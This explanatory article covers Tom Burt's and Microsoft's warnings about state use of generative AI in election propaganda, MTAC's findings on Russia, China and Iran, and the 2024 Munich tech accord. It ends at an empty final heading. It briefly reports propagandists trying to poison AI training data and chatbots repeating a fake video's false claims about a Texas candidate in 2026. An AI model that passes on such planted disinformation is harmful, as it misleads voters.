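# Tom Burt's warnings about AI, foreign influence operations and the 2024 elections

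## What Tom Burt said about AI and foreign influence operations

Tom Burt was Microsoft's corporate vice president for Customer Security and Trust, the organisation that handles security policy, acts against cybercrime and studies propaganda by foreign states. In 2023 and 2024 he warned, in interviews and company posts, that foreign governments, chiefly Russia and China, were using generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request) to improve the propaganda they aim at other countries. He also argued that authoritarian governments would have an advantage in this field that democracies would find hard to counter.

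Burt was a trial lawyer at a Seattle firm before he joined Microsoft, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Tom Burt*. He joined the company in 1995 and ran its litigation group from 1996 to 2007, according to Aspen Digital's *AI Elections Advisory Council*, a page on a group of experts, including Burt, from government, industry and civil society who shared what they knew during the US elections. He later led Microsoft's Digital Trust team. A biography in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) describes his staff as a mix of engineers, lawyers, policy advocates, data analysts and cybercrime investigators. He still held the post in October 2024, and Amy Hogan-Burney holds it now.

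Burt relied particularly on the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which investigates influence operations by states, to study propaganda. Its head, Clint Watts, told GZERO Media (2023) that the team had been a separate company, Miburo, until Microsoft bought it in 2022. Burt managed the analysts, but they and Watts did most of the writing.

### Influence operations, cyberattacks and fakes

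An influence operation is a covert or deceptive campaign by a state to change what people in another country believe or do. States often combine these operations with cyberattacks, which break into computers or damage them. In a post on Microsoft's blog in October 2023, Burt gave the example of Iran, which attacked the Albanian government's systems in 2022 and then ran a coordinated propaganda campaign.

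Propagandists can use several kinds of fake content. A deepfake is realistic audio, video or imagery, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. A cheapfake is a simple forgery that needs no advanced AI, such as a false story under a real newspaper's logo. AI-enhanced content is mostly authentic material with one AI-made element, such as a fake voice over real footage. Burt usually spoke of "imagery" or "synthetic" content, which is a wider category than deepfakes. For example, an AI-made picture of a street that never existed is synthetic, but it isn't a deepfake because it doesn't misrepresent what anyone said or did.

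Burt had written about deepfakes well before ChatGPT. In September 2020, he and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, announced two tools in *New steps to combat disinformation*. Video Authenticator estimated the percentage chance that someone had manipulated a photo or video, and scored video frame by frame. It looked for the boundary where a false face blends into the real picture, and for faint fading or grey elements that the eye may miss. The other tool let a publisher attach digital fingerprints and certificates to a file for a reader's browser to check. This was an early form of content provenance, signed data that records who made a file, when and with what tool.

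Burt and Horvitz thought it "inevitable" that deepfakes would beat conventional detection technology. They offered Video Authenticator as short-term help for the 2020 US election and provenance as the longer-term answer. They also cited a Princeton catalogue of 96 foreign influence campaigns between 2013 and 2019, 93% of which had created original content, so states were already making a lot of their own material before generative AI made this cheaper.

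### The statements of 2023

In early June 2023 Burt attended the Shangri-La Dialogue, a conference of defence chiefs in Singapore, and Microsoft published an edited interview with him from the trip. The interviewer asked whether AI was making attacks more sophisticated. "Not yet," Burt answered, though he mentioned reports that criminals were using language models to write more persuasive phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. He did see adversaries using AI in their propaganda. Russia and China had both invested extensively in global influence networks, he said, and AI tools were beginning to improve the videos, images and text those networks produced. "I expect we will see this trend continue," he said.

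Burt wrote a signed introduction and an accompanying blog post for Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report, which the company presented on 5 October 2023. In the introduction, he predicted that attackers would use AI to refine phishing and develop malware, and that AI-powered defence would help turn back cyberattacks. His predictions did not cover propaganda, but in the post on Microsoft's blog he wrote that attackers were already using AI to "improve influence operations with synthetic imagery". He added that generative models could create realistic text, images, video and audio for spreading misinformation.

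The same post ends with elections. Burt wrote that some 75% of eligible citizens in democratic nations would have the chance to vote in the next year and a half, and he called safe elections a cornerstone of collective defence. He did not connect this to the post's earlier passage on synthetic media, so the two passages do not amount to a forecast that synthetic media would disrupt the votes of 2024. The closest he came was to say that influence operations paired with cyberattacks are most dangerous during armed conflicts and national elections, but that remark was not about AI.

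His fullest statement came the same month on Microsoft's *Public Sector Future*, a podcast for people who work in government. Burt told the host, Alvaro Vitta, that states and criminals were using generative AI mainly to polish the language of phishing messages, and that states were also using it to produce "more convincing imagery and video" for influence operations. He said he had seen no significant evidence of attackers using AI to write malware. He called himself both optimistic and pessimistic about AI. He was optimistic about cyber defence but "much less optimistic" about influence operations by governments.

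Burt was mostly hopeful in an interview for Microsoft's TechTalk series that looked ahead to 2024. *AI and the future of cybersecurity*, Microsoft's written summary of the interview, mentions adversaries' use of deepfakes in half a sentence, then gives Burt's view that AI can give defenders a disproportionate advantage. He hoped people would look back on 2024 as the year of transition "from losing these battles to winning these battles". These battles included attempts to influence election outcomes, but he spoke of them together with cybercrime and hacking, so the remark does little to offset the pessimism in the podcast.

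### The ban on state-backed hackers

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, named five state-backed hacking groups that had been using OpenAI's language models. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gives the details.

| Group | State | What it used language models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence) | Research on satellite communication and radar; basic scripting |
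| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea; drafting text for phishing; studying known software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (linked to the Revolutionary Guard) | Phishing emails, including one aimed at prominent feminists; code; ways to evade detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on technologies and software flaws; scripts; translation and messages to manipulate targets |
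| Salmon Typhoon | China | Questions about intelligence agencies and notable people; translating technical papers; fixing code |

Salmon Typhoon also asked for help with code that looked malicious, and the model declined. The companies closed the groups' accounts. Neither company thought the hackers had gained much. Microsoft had seen no particularly novel techniques, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) repeats an earlier finding that GPT-4 added only "limited, incremental capabilities" to what attackers could already do with public non-AI tools.

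At the same time, Microsoft announced a policy of cutting off or restricting access for known hostile groups it detected using its AI services. It would also alert other AI providers whose services these groups were using, exchange information with them and other partners, and report publicly on its actions. In Reuters' *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran* (2024), Burt said the ban applied whether or not a group had broken a law or the terms of service: "we don't want them to have access to this technology". He said he had seen no breakthroughs by the hackers, who were using the models "like any other user". The ban did not cover Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Burt said AI was treated more strictly because it was new and "incredibly powerful". He would not say how many accounts the companies had suspended.

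The disclosure is only marginally relevant to his warnings about propaganda, because all five groups were hackers and Microsoft described none of them as producing material for a foreign public. However, the ban also covered groups that run influence operations, which Microsoft calls "advanced persistent manipulators".

### October 2024

Burt wrote about propaganda again on 15 October 2024, three weeks before the US presidential election, in Microsoft's *Escalating Cyber Threats Demand Stronger Global Defense and Cooperation*, a post on that year's Digital Defense Report. He wrote that hostile groups had begun experimenting with AI in 2023. In influence operations, groups tied to China favoured AI-generated images, while groups tied to Russia mostly used AI audio. He added, "So far, we have not observed this content being effective in swaying audiences." His 2023 statements had included no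 comparable assessment.

Burt was describing what Microsoft's analysts had noticed, not a measurement. Counting how many people saw an item is much easier than finding out whether it changed what they believed or how they voted, and he cited no survey or experiment on the second question. The report he was introducing covered July 2023 to June 2024, so it also did not cover the last months of the campaign. Still, Burt's own team was looking for such effects, and a stronger warning would have found a ready audience at the time.

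The Associated Press quoted him the same day, in a story that ABC News ran as *Cyber criminals are increasingly helping Russia and China target the US*. Burt spoke about states increasingly working with criminal hackers. He had no evidence that Russia, China and Iran were sharing resources with one another, but he expected Russia and Iran to speed up their cyber operations against the United States as election day approached. None of the remarks the story attributes to him are about AI.

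### How much of the warning was Burt's

Burt's remarks on AI in propaganda are only a few sentences each, usually within a longer discussion of hacking, ransomware or regulation. Among the posts Microsoft files under deepfakes, only the one from 2020 has his byline. The 2024 posts on elections and AI are by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Watts. The bylines on Microsoft's cyber influence posts are similar, with Watts appearing most often.

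In 2023 and 2024 Burt talked about propagandists having better images, video and text. He did not forecast that a deepfake would decide an election, and he hardly mentioned deepfaked candidates, who dominated press coverage before 2024. Watts did discuss them, telling a conference in September 2024 that audiences had been "remarkably brilliant" at spotting deepfakes in crowds, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

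### Who gains from AI

In the October 2023 podcast, Burt gave his full argument about who benefits from AI. He reached opposite conclusions for computer security and for efforts to influence public opinion.

Burt concluded that AI should give cyber defenders the advantage over the intermediate to longer term, because building a strong AI system takes expert technologists, billions of dollars and data. The experts are scarce, and the big cloud companies employ many of them. The money is needed for supercomputers to train the models and data centres to answer each prompt, and few governments or companies can spend that much. Attackers have no data comparable to Microsoft's, which Burt said was receiving 65 trillion signals a day from its customers' devices and networks and could train AI on them to recognise and block suspicious activity.

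Experts and money do not distinguish defenders from the attackers Burt worried about most, because a large state can have both, and he counted some governments among those able to pay. His argument therefore depends on the data, which he called "the big advantage". This is also the premise most flattering to his employer, Microsoft. In the same conversation, he urged governments to move to the cloud and promoted a forthcoming Microsoft security product. This commercial interest does not make his reasoning wrong, but it is relevant to judging it.

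Burt said states were already using AI to improve the text and imagery in their influence operations. Authoritarian governments, he argued, are not constrained by principles of free speech and democracy as most Western democracies are. Russia and China had used that lack of constraint to build networks of people, online outlets and traditional media on every continent, and he considered them "way ahead of the West" in technique, networks and willingness to use them. He therefore expected them to have an asymmetric advantage, and found it very hard to see how democracies could respond effectively.

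Only the first premise of that argument concerns AI. The rest would have been just as true in 2015, so Burt was describing an existing lead that he expected AI to widen. He did not specify how free speech holds democracies back. It may stop them from running covert propaganda of their own or from suppressing what others spread, and these handicaps call for different remedies. The second explanation fits his contrast better. Security software can block a malicious program by default and few people will object, but a democratic government that blocks a misleading story by default has a constitutional problem.

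Burt's conclusion also depends on a premise he never stated, that better-made content persuades more people. If it doesn't, a state could improve its pictures for years without gaining any influence. He did say that Russia and China were "very effective" at influence operations, but he was describing the whole apparatus, including their networks, and gave no evidence of how much AI contributed. His October 2024 post is evidence against the premise, at least for the content Microsoft had seen by then. The argument could reasonably rest on volume instead, since AI lets the same staff produce far more material in more languages, even if no single item works better. But in 2023 Burt spoke of quality, not volume, and the extra material would still have to reach people and persuade some of them.

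### The cost of computing

In June 2023, Burt said that expense was holding attackers back from using AI, a view that has held up less well than his other views. The interviewer had suggested that computing resources might explain why few attackers were using AI yet. Burt agreed, citing the cost and difficulty of building supercomputer data centres and obtaining the specialised chips. He was talking about people who carry out cyberattacks and cannot have meant propagandists, because he had just said that propagandists were already using AI.

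The explanation holds for anyone who wants to build a leading model from scratch, but hackers rarely need to do that. The groups in the February 2024 disclosure used OpenAI's service, so they didn't need a supercomputer of their own. Burt had partly anticipated this in the Singapore interview, where he said that companies must keep such computing resources away from "the bad actors". The 2024 ban was an attempt to do so.

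A company can enforce such a ban only where it controls access. In July 2023, a month after the interview, Meta released Llama 2, a language model that people could download and run on their own machines, and other developers have since published far more capable ones. A group that runs such a model has no account that a company can close, and it can train away the safeguards. In October 2023 Vitta, the podcast host, told Burt that criminals had their own versions of GPT-style tools without the usual controls. Cheap models also weaken the premise about money in Burt's case for defenders. They weaken the one about data much less, because downloading a model does not give an attacker Microsoft's data on its customers' networks.

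The Associated Press (2025) reported that Microsoft counted over 200 cases in July 2025 in which hostile states had made fake online material with AI, over twice the count for July 2024 and more than ten times the figure for 2023. Microsoft counted only the cases it found, so better detection may explain part of the rise, and the count doesn't measure how many people saw or believed the material. The increase does support Burt's expectation that the trend in propaganda would continue. His "not yet" about attacks is now out of date. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) examines how AI is accelerating them.

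## How Russia, China and Iran used generative AI

Most of the public evidence on this subject comes from MTAC, which published five reports on the US election between November 2023 and October 2024. Microsoft benefits if people think AI does elections little harm, because it sells AI, but it also benefits if foreign threats look serious, because it sells security. In *Securing US Elections from Nation-State Adversaries*, his testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Smith (2024) described Microsoft as "heavily invested in AI". US intelligence agencies backed some of MTAC's findings about who made which content, but did much less to confirm its judgements about how far AI content spread.

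### From forecast to assessment

Microsoft's *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023), MTAC's first report, warned that 2024 might be the first presidential election in which several authoritarian states interfered at once. MTAC considered Russia the most committed and capable of them, because the result would affect American support for Ukraine. It expected Russia to reuse its existing accounts and outlets and to make more use of generative AI. Since at least July 2023, groups tied to Russia had been publishing videos that imitated real news coverage, and MTAC thought these would improve as the technology did. It expected Iran to act late and to combine hacking with propaganda. It thought Taiwan's election in January 2024 might offer a preview of what China would do.

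Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (April 2024) reported that Russia, China and Iran had all made some content with generative AI since the previous summer. Little of it had reached many people, and only a few items had deceived anyone. The fear that polished deepfake videos would cause mass deception "has not borne out", the report said. Fake news stories that simply carried a real outlet's logo drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video Microsoft's team had assessed.

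MTAC's emphasis changed a lot in five months. In November it presented AI as a tool that would strengthen Russian propaganda, but in April it expected the simplest manipulations to have the most impact. The two reports are compatible, since MTAC was predicting what Russia would try in the first and judging what had worked in the second.

### Russia

In April 2024 MTAC was tracking at least 70 sets of Russia-affiliated activity aimed at damaging Ukraine's reputation. Russia's Presidential Administration backed the most prolific groups or had ties to them. In 2016 Russia had relied mainly on its intelligence services and the Internet Research Agency, a company known as the "troll farm".

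The group that reached the most Americans was one Microsoft calls Storm-1516. It usually passed a false story along in four steps:

1. Someone posing as a whistleblower or citizen journalist tells the story in a video, which the group posts on a channel created for the purpose.
2. A network of websites covers the video as news. The sites look unrelated, but the group manages them or has ties to them. Some are based in the Middle East and Africa, and others have American-sounding names, such as DC Weekly and the misspelt Miami Chronical.
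3. Russian expatriates, officials and sympathisers share the coverage.
4. After some days or weeks, American users repeat the story, probably without knowing where it came from.

None of these steps needs AI, and the method doesn't require much polish. In a video from 25 September 2024, a man pretending to be a park ranger said that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, had killed an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. The YouTube channel that carried it had no other videos. Storm-1516's websites repeated the story, and a correspondent for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, linked to one of them. In Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), MTAC called the video clearly scripted and unconvincing, but thought the group's strength was building a superficial trail of evidence around a sensational story.

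MTAC and Smith described six Russian videos from 2024 in enough detail to compare how they were made and how far they went.

| Video | Date | How it was made | Recorded reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian soldiers burn an effigy of Donald Trump | May | Staged | Several million impressions |
| Harris supporters attack a Trump supporter | Late August | Staged | At least 5 million impressions |
| Harris was involved in a hit-and-run | Early September | Staged | Over 2 million views in a week |
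| Harris mocks Trump over attempts on his life | Mid-September | AI-made voice | Tens of thousands of views on X |
| Harris kills a rhinoceros | 25 September | Staged | No figure given |
| Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, accused of sexual assault | 16 October | Manipulated, method disputed | Nearly 5 million views on X within a day |

Impressions count how often a platform displays an item, so these figures are not numbers of people.

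The September clip with the AI-made voice is the clearest deepfake of the six. In it, a synthetic Harris says that Trump refused to "even die with dignity". Russian-language accounts posted it on X and Telegram, but it gained tens of thousands of views only after an RT correspondent reposted it on 23 September. MTAC classed it as AI-enhanced, and Bloomberg's *Russia Smeared Kamala Harris With Deepfake Video, Microsoft Says* (2024) describes it as fake audio of Harris at a rally.

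Microsoft's publicity blurred the difference between acted and AI-made videos. Its blog post announcing the October findings (Microsoft, 2024) introduced the Harris videos as "AI-enhanced deepfake videos" and listed the rhinoceros story among them. The full report describes that video as an on-camera interview with an impersonator, without mentioning AI.

The Walz video is harder to classify. In it, a man makes a baseless accusation about Walz's time at Mankato West High School. MTAC attributed the video to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, also blamed pro-Kremlin propagandists. Fact-checkers identified the video as manipulated, but other researchers were unsure how or how much it had been altered. It spread faster than any other video in the table. If AI altered the man's face or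 voice, one of Russia's most-watched fakes of the campaign was partly AI-made, which would weaken MTAC's conclusion that cruder techniques have "much more impact and reach".

Another weakness of that conclusion is that the difference in views may reflect who spread the videos as much as how they were made. An experienced network distributed Storm-1516's staged videos, and MTAC did not link the Harris voice clip to that network.

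Other Russian groups also relied mainly on older methods. Storm-1679 put out videos under the branding of Fox News, the FBI and Wired, and drew more engagement after it moved from Telegram to X in September 2024. Volga Flood, also known as Rybar, a media business with dozens of employees, posted two deceptively edited videos of Harris. Ruza Flood, better known as Doppelganger, ran a network of forged news sites. James Rubin, who led the State Department's work against foreign disinformation, had found much the same in Europe. He told Bloomberg that AI was a factor, "but what's mostly a factor is old-fashioned media".

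### China

China used AI more than Russia did, mostly for pictures, memes and video. Its most prolific group is Spamouflage, which Microsoft first called Storm-1376 and later Taizi Flood. Microsoft links the group to China's Ministry of Public Security. Its campaigns have run across more than 175 websites and in 58 languages, according to Dark Reading.

In August 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China Using AI-Generated Content to Sow Division in US, Microsoft Finds*, the group spread a story that the US government had deliberately started the wildfires on Maui, Hawaii, to test a weapon. Accounts linked to the Chinese Communist Party published AI-generated images alongside the story. Because the fires were real, the images only had to draw attention to a false explanation of them.

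The group tried more directly to influence Taiwan's election in January 2024. Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics maker Foxconn, had dropped out of the presidential race the previous November. On election day the group posted a recording on YouTube, probably AI-made, in which he seemed to endorse another candidate. Gou denied that it was genuine, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers turn to AI to meddle in elections*. The group also promoted AI-generated memes that accused the front-runner, Lai Ching-te, of corruption, and a video in which a woman claimed that he had illegitimate children. It made some of its clips with CapCut, an editing tool owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. A 300-page e-book of scandalous claims about the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen, served as a script for AI-generated newsreaders, Rappler (2024) reported.

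Watts said this was the first time Microsoft's analysts had seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Lai won, though the fakes might still have lost him some votes. Microsoft judged that such content had little success in swaying audiences. It added that China's experiments "may prove effective down the line" (Taipei Times, 2024).

In the United States, Chinese accounts posed as American voters, mostly conservative ones, and asked followers for their views on divisive issues. Smith thought this might be a way to gather intelligence on the electorate. In the previous election cycle, these accounts had posted their own infographics and memes, which mostly failed. In 2024 they edited clips from mainstream news broadcasts into short videos, and some that attacked the Biden administration reached hundreds of thousands of views. China used AI more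 than Russia or Iran did, but its best recorded results with American voters came from these edits of real footage.

From July 2024, Taizi Flood also attacked Republican members of Congress who had criticised China. It used antisemitic language against Barry Moore of Alabama and accused Michael McCaul of Texas of insider trading. About two dozen accounts accused Marco Rubio of corruption, although he was not up for re-election that year. Taizi Flood criticised Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and then promoted her Democratic opponent, Gloria Johnson. The posts about Moore drew some responses from real users, but the campaign against Blackburn drew almost none. MTAC's account of these campaigns does not mention AI.

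### Iran

Iran's most consequential operation in 2024 was a hack that didn't need synthetic content, because the stolen documents were genuine. In June a group that Microsoft calls Mint Sandstorm, which works for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, broke into an American political operative's personal account and used it to send a phishing email to a presidential campaign staff member. Microsoft's software blocked the email. In September ODNI, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that Iranian hackers had stolen private material from Trump's campaign and sent it to news organisations and to people then associated with Biden's campaign. The Justice Department indicted three members of the Revolutionary Guard on 27 September.

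Cotton Sandstorm, another group under the Revolutionary Guard, had spread election propaganda before. In 2020 it emailed voters in Florida while posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right American group, and told them to "vote for Trump or else!" In April 2024 it probed election-related websites in some swing states, and in May it scouted major American news outlets. MTAC expected a new propaganda campaign from the group, but had not seen one by 23 October.

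Two other Iranian efforts addressed Americans directly. Storm-2035 ran websites disguised as local US news outlets, each publishing about eight articles a week. A persona called Bushnell's Men urged Americans to boycott the election because both candidates supported Israel.

AI played a minor part in Iran's operations. Microsoft's one-line summary of its August 2024 report lists AI, fake news sites and hacking among the tools of Iran-linked groups. Microsoft's October report describes no AI-made item from Iran.

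### When AI content travelled further

The April 2024 report listed five conditions under which AI content was more likely to spread or deceive.

AI-enhanced content was more effective than fully generated content. Entirely synthetic videos of Vladimir Putin or Volodymyr Zelensky were common by then, but viewers usually debunked them quickly because everything in them was fake. Adding a synthetic voice to genuine footage, as in the later Harris clip, costs less and leaves fewer signs of fakery for viewers to notice.

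Fake audio was more effective than fake video. MTAC cited a fake recording of a politician and a journalist that circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election. A believable voice takes less computing power to produce than a believable video, and listeners can't check lips, hands or shadows for signs of fakery.

Fakes also worked better in private than in public, because people who hear a cloned voice on the phone have nobody with them to point out signs that it is fake. The Biden robocall of January 2024 reached people this way.

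People are also more easily deceived during a crisis, when they are frightened or the facts are still unclear. MTAC's example is the Maui images.

Fakes of lesser-known people were harder to spot than fakes of famous ones. American voters had seen hundreds of videos of the presidential candidates, but few would know how a local election worker looks or sounds. MTAC gave the election worker as a hypothetical risk. The Walz video may be an actual example, since almost no viewer could have known the man in it.

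The analysts drew these conditions from incidents they had logged, not from experiments, and the conditions overlap. Fake audio often arrives by phone, so it is hard to tell whether the audio or the private setting makes it effective. The conditions do fit the later Harris voice clip, which drew little attention. It was AI-enhanced and relied on audio, but it featured one of the best-known people in the country and appeared on a public platform.

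In September 2024, Watts expanded on the point about private settings. The Washington Times reported that he praised crowds for spotting deepfakes but said people tend to get duped "when they're alone". By then, his team had logged hundreds of cases over 14 months in which Russia, China and Iran used AI. He said that Russian groups had all tried deepfakes and had gone back to "bread-and-butter, small video manipulations". This is good evidence of what the propagandists thought worked. The claim that crowds are good at spotting deepfakes is less certain, because a deepfake that fooled everyone would not be logged as one.

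MTAC also warned in its April findings that any sophisticated deepfake launched to influence the November vote would probably be made with a tool that had not yet come on the market. Two weeks before the election, the team still expected AI to account for only a small part of the manipulated material voters would see.

### Microsoft's counts since 2024

Microsoft (2025) counted over 200 AI-made items in July 2025 in its annual report, which charts such samples from January 2023 onwards. California Insider reported that the figure had more than quadrupled in a year, while the Associated Press reported that it had more than doubled.

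Microsoft's analysts also reported that some groups, which they call "AI-first actors", had begun to prioritize AI-generated material over older techniques and to flood audiences with it, instead of hoping for one spectacular fake. Others made digital copies of trusted news presenters, or tried to plant propaganda in the data that companies use to train AI models. The move towards flooding audiences fits concerns about the volume of AI-generated material better than it fits Burt's 2023 remarks about more convincing imagery.

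According to Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today's nation-state threats* (2025), MTAC rates impact by how many people see an item, how sensitive its subject and timing are, and how long it keeps circulating, rather than by such counts. None of the three criteria measures whether the item changed anyone's mind. Using these criteria, the team estimates that about 5% of groups cause 95% of the impact. A large amount of AI content from the other 95% of groups would raise the count but change little else.

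The 2026 edition came out on 1 October 2026 and covers July 2025 to June 2026. In its overview, Microsoft (2026) warns that synthetic content is eroding confidence in digital communications, as people become easier to manipulate and less willing to trust genuine sources. The overview adds no new count to the 2025 series on AI content made by states.

Evidence from the November 2026 US midterms came largely from other sources. According to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), The New York Times reported in September, citing US intelligence assessments, that Russia was using AI-generated disinformation ahead of the vote. In October, deepfaked celebrities were telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026) reported that Mark Warner and Jim Himes, two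 senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, said Russia was running an online campaign against candidates for Congress. Bond (2026) reported in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups renewing tactics from earlier elections.

One of these cases involved an AI tool made by Microsoft, which has supplied most of the evidence on this subject. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It resembled the Walz video of 2024, but this one was probably AI-generated. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. MTAC's reports on the 2024 election had treated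 AI as a tool for making propaganda, but in Texas AI products also spread it.

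## The Munich accord and Microsoft's part in it

On 7 November 2023, the day MTAC published its first report on the US election, Microsoft announced its own plan for the 2024 elections. *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections* (Smith and Hutson, 2023) set out five promises. Teresa Hutson was Microsoft's corporate vice president for Technology for Fundamental Rights.

1. A tool called Content Credentials as a Service would let campaigns attach signed records of origin to their images and videos.
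2. A Campaign Success Team, within Microsoft's philanthropic arm, would advise campaigns on AI, propaganda and security.
3. An Election Communications Hub would connect election authorities with Microsoft's security staff in the days and weeks before a vote.
4. Microsoft would support new laws, starting with the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. This bipartisan US Senate bill would ban deceptive AI content about federal candidates in political advertising, with exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms.
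5. Bing would direct voters to reliable sources on how to vote.

Microsoft could do most of this alone, but it could not stop someone from making a fake with another company's software and spreading it on another company's platform.

### The announcement in Munich

On 16 February 2024, twenty companies announced the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political leaders and security officials. The signatories included developers of AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Stability AI, and platforms where fakes spread, such as Meta, TikTok and X. Seven more joined later, and the conference, which coordinates the group, lists 27. Microsoft accounts for three of them because its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub signed separately. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, is not on the list.

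Smith explained the need for the accord in Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024). The year before, the company's AI for Good Lab had used off-the-shelf products and less than $20 of computing time to make fake videos of him. They showed him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, with matching lip movements and what sounded like his own voice. Smith speaks only a few words of either language. He also cited the Biden robocall, a series of deepfakes of the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and a Russian effort that spliced fake audio into real news footage. By the end of 2023, he wrote, everyone seemed to agree that something had to happen, but too few people were doing enough.

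The demonstration showed that a convincing fake was cheap to make. Smith said only that the videos would seem genuine to someone who didn't know him, and the demonstration did not test whether they would fool people who did.

Burt's connection to the accord was indirect. Smith presented it for Microsoft, and Hutson later answered a senator's questions about it. A team called Democracy Forward did much of the work with parties and campaigns. Its director of information integrity, Masterson (2023), had spoken for Microsoft at a Senate forum on AI and elections. Burt's analysts at MTAC worked with the AI for Good Lab on detecting deepfakes. Neither Smith's post nor Microsoft's letter to the senator mentions Burt, and there is no evidence that he negotiated the text.

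### What the companies agreed to do

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) defines "Deceptive AI Election Content" as convincing AI-generated audio, video and images of two kinds. One kind deceptively fakes or alters the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials or "other key stakeholders" in an election. The other gives voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote.

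The companies set seven goals: prevention, provenance, detection, responsive protection, evaluation, public awareness and resilience. They committed to eight steps, which Smith sorted into three groups.

| Purpose | Commitment | Examples in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Make fakes harder to produce | Develop technology to identify AI-made images or certify where content came from | Watermarks, signed metadata, detection software |
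| | Assess AI models for the risk of deceptive election content | None |
| Detect and answer fakes | Seek to detect such content on their platforms | Detection software, origin labels, reports from users |
| | Seek to address it "appropriately" | Published policies, labels giving context |
| | Share best practices and explore ways to share tools and signals | None |
| Inform the public | Be open about how they deal with such content | Published policies, updates on research |
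| | Keep consulting civil society groups and academics | Established channels or events |
| | Support public awareness | Education campaigns, open-source tools |

None of the accord's eight steps is devoted to its goal of evaluation. The companies said they would jointly learn from what happened, but no step commits them to a joint review after the elections.

### How content provenance works

The accord relies heavily on provenance, which Burt and Horvitz had recommended in 2020 as the longer-term answer to deepfakes. When someone makes or edits a file with a participating tool, the tool writes a provenance record, including any use of AI, and signs it cryptographically to tie it to that file. If somebody later changes the file without updating the record, the two no longer match, and checking software can warn the viewer. On sites that support the C2PA standard, people can click an icon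 on the picture to read its history.

This record is metadata, which is attached to the picture rather than part of it, so a screenshot copies the picture without the record. Smith acknowledged that bad actors can strip the metadata, and he described two additional methods. A watermark is an invisible signal in the image itself, so it may survive when the metadata doesn't. A fingerprint is a code calculated from the image, which a company can store in a database beside the original record. Someone who finds a stripped copy can then use the fingerprint to find that record. Neither method is foolproof, and in October 2024 CyberScoop reported experts' warnings that watermarking was still immature and easy to bypass.

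A propagandist can also use a tool that never adds such signals. Most genuine photographs have no provenance record either, so viewers can't conclude much from a missing one. Provenance helps a campaign prove that a video is its own more than it helps a voter tell whether a clip is fake. Microsoft conceded in *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections* that credentials alone were "not a panacea".

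### What the text left out

The accord does not cover written propaganda, although Burt had named text among the things AI was improving and Russia relied on networks of false news sites. It also does not cover fakes made without AI, known as cheapfakes. The signatories acknowledged that these could serve the same purposes but made no commitment about them. Russia's staged videos, which drew some of its largest recorded audiences in 2024, were therefore outside the accord. China's AI images of the Maui fires were also outside it because they depicted no candidate or official and gave no voting information. The definition also excludes chatbots' written answers, such as those that repeated the false claims about James Talarico in 2026.

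The companies also exempted models intended for research or mainly for business customers, saying that these carry different risks. Microsoft went further than the accord required, telling the Senate that it added credentials to images from both its consumer products and the tools it sells to businesses through its Azure cloud service.

Even within its scope, the accord requires little of the companies. They committed to "seeking to detect" fakes and "working toward" labelling AI-made content, so a company that tried and failed could still comply. They agreed to act in line with their own policies, and only "through 2024". The accord sets no penalties or reporting schedule.

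### The case for a voluntary text

Smith's main argument was that it would not be proper for the technology industry to protect elections by itself, even if it could, because nobody had elected its executives. He wanted governments to enforce existing laws and write new ones. Time was also short, with more than 65 countries due to vote between March and the end of the year.

The signatories' businesses also differed widely. Arm designs processors, while TikTok distributes videos to the public. In its launch announcement, the Munich Security Conference (2024) said the commitments applied where relevant to a company's services. The text also called for platforms to take care to protect satire, art, documentary work and political speech, which a strict duty to remove fakes could have put at risk.

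Politicians at the launch mostly welcomed the accord. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, and his Republican colleague Lindsey Graham issued a joint statement supporting it. Věra Jourová of the European Commission said she would support voluntary action but would insist on "full compliance with all the laws".

The Brennan Center, a left-leaning policy institute at New York University, praised the companies for signing but wanted a way to tell whether they kept their pledges. It called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" (Brennan Center, 2024). A year later, in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), it added that the accord had no independent audits or agreed measures of progress and had not included civil society groups as participants.

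Smith's point about legitimacy is a good reason for companies not to write the rules for elections, but it does not answer these objections. Companies can let outsiders inspect their conduct without a mandate from voters, and an audit would have made a voluntary promise more credible without limiting anyone's speech.

### What Microsoft delivered

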